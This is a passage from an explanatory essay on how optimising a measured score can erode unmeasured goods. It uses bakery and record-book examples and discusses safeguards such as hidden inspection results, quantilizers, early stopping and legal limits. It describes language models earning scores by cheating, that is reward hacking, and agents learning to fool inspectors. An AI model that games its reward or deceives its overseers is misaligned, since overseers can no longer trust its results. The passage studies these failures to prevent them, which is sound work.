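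A language model's traits are connected, so training it for a score also changes qualities that nobody scored. If the model earns the score by solving problems, some of its other abilities may improve, but if it earns the score by cheating, its behaviour in other situations may get worse. Stronger optimisation makes cheating more likely wherever cheating is the easier way to score.

### What would keep the link intact

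The link between a measured good and an unmeasured one is safest when the unmeasured one has no substitute. A restaurant that counts satisfied customers can replace its cooks but not its customers' satisfaction, because satisfaction is part of what it counts. An unmeasured good that is only a means to the measured one could be replaced. Being hard to replace protects it for now, but can also make a substitute more valuable. Software companies still need human effort because AI can't yet do all the work, but the more a shortage of that effort limits output, the more a company gains by finding a substitute. For the same reason, the bakery owner would give up nearly half his budget for a machine that only matched his healthy bakers.

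Faking must also be harder than doing the real thing. In the record-book example, if inspectors struck out half of the false entries, the manager would start faking only when g reached 8/3 instead of 4/3. The Indian teacher bonuses had a similar safeguard, because outsiders ran the tests. But inspectors have to get better at catching fakes as fast as the manager gets better at faking. Baker and colleagues' experiment suggests leaving some of the inspectors' findings out of the manager's target, so that he doesn't learn how to deceive them.

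A limit on change can help even if a substitute or a fake exists. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of options instead of taking the best one. Suppose one plan in a thousand is a fake and has the highest score. A maximiser will always choose it, but a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 per cent will choose it only one time in a hundred. The quantilizer will also usually miss the best genuine plan. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so any safety margin they leave must be partly a guess.

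A law can set a limit as well. Suppose it requires the bakery to spend at least 4 on health, whatever machines it has.

| Machine's productivity, m | Output without the law | Output with the law | Loaves the law costs the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 55 | 48 | 7 |
| 10 | 123 | 96 | 27 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 816 | 384 |

When m is 10, the law raises true utility from 6.2 to 19.6 if people want bread and health together, but lowers it from 124 to 104 if the two add up. In either case, the owner's reason to evade the law or lobby for its repeal grows with every improvement in the machine, and is weakest before he has a machine, when he loses nothing by the law.
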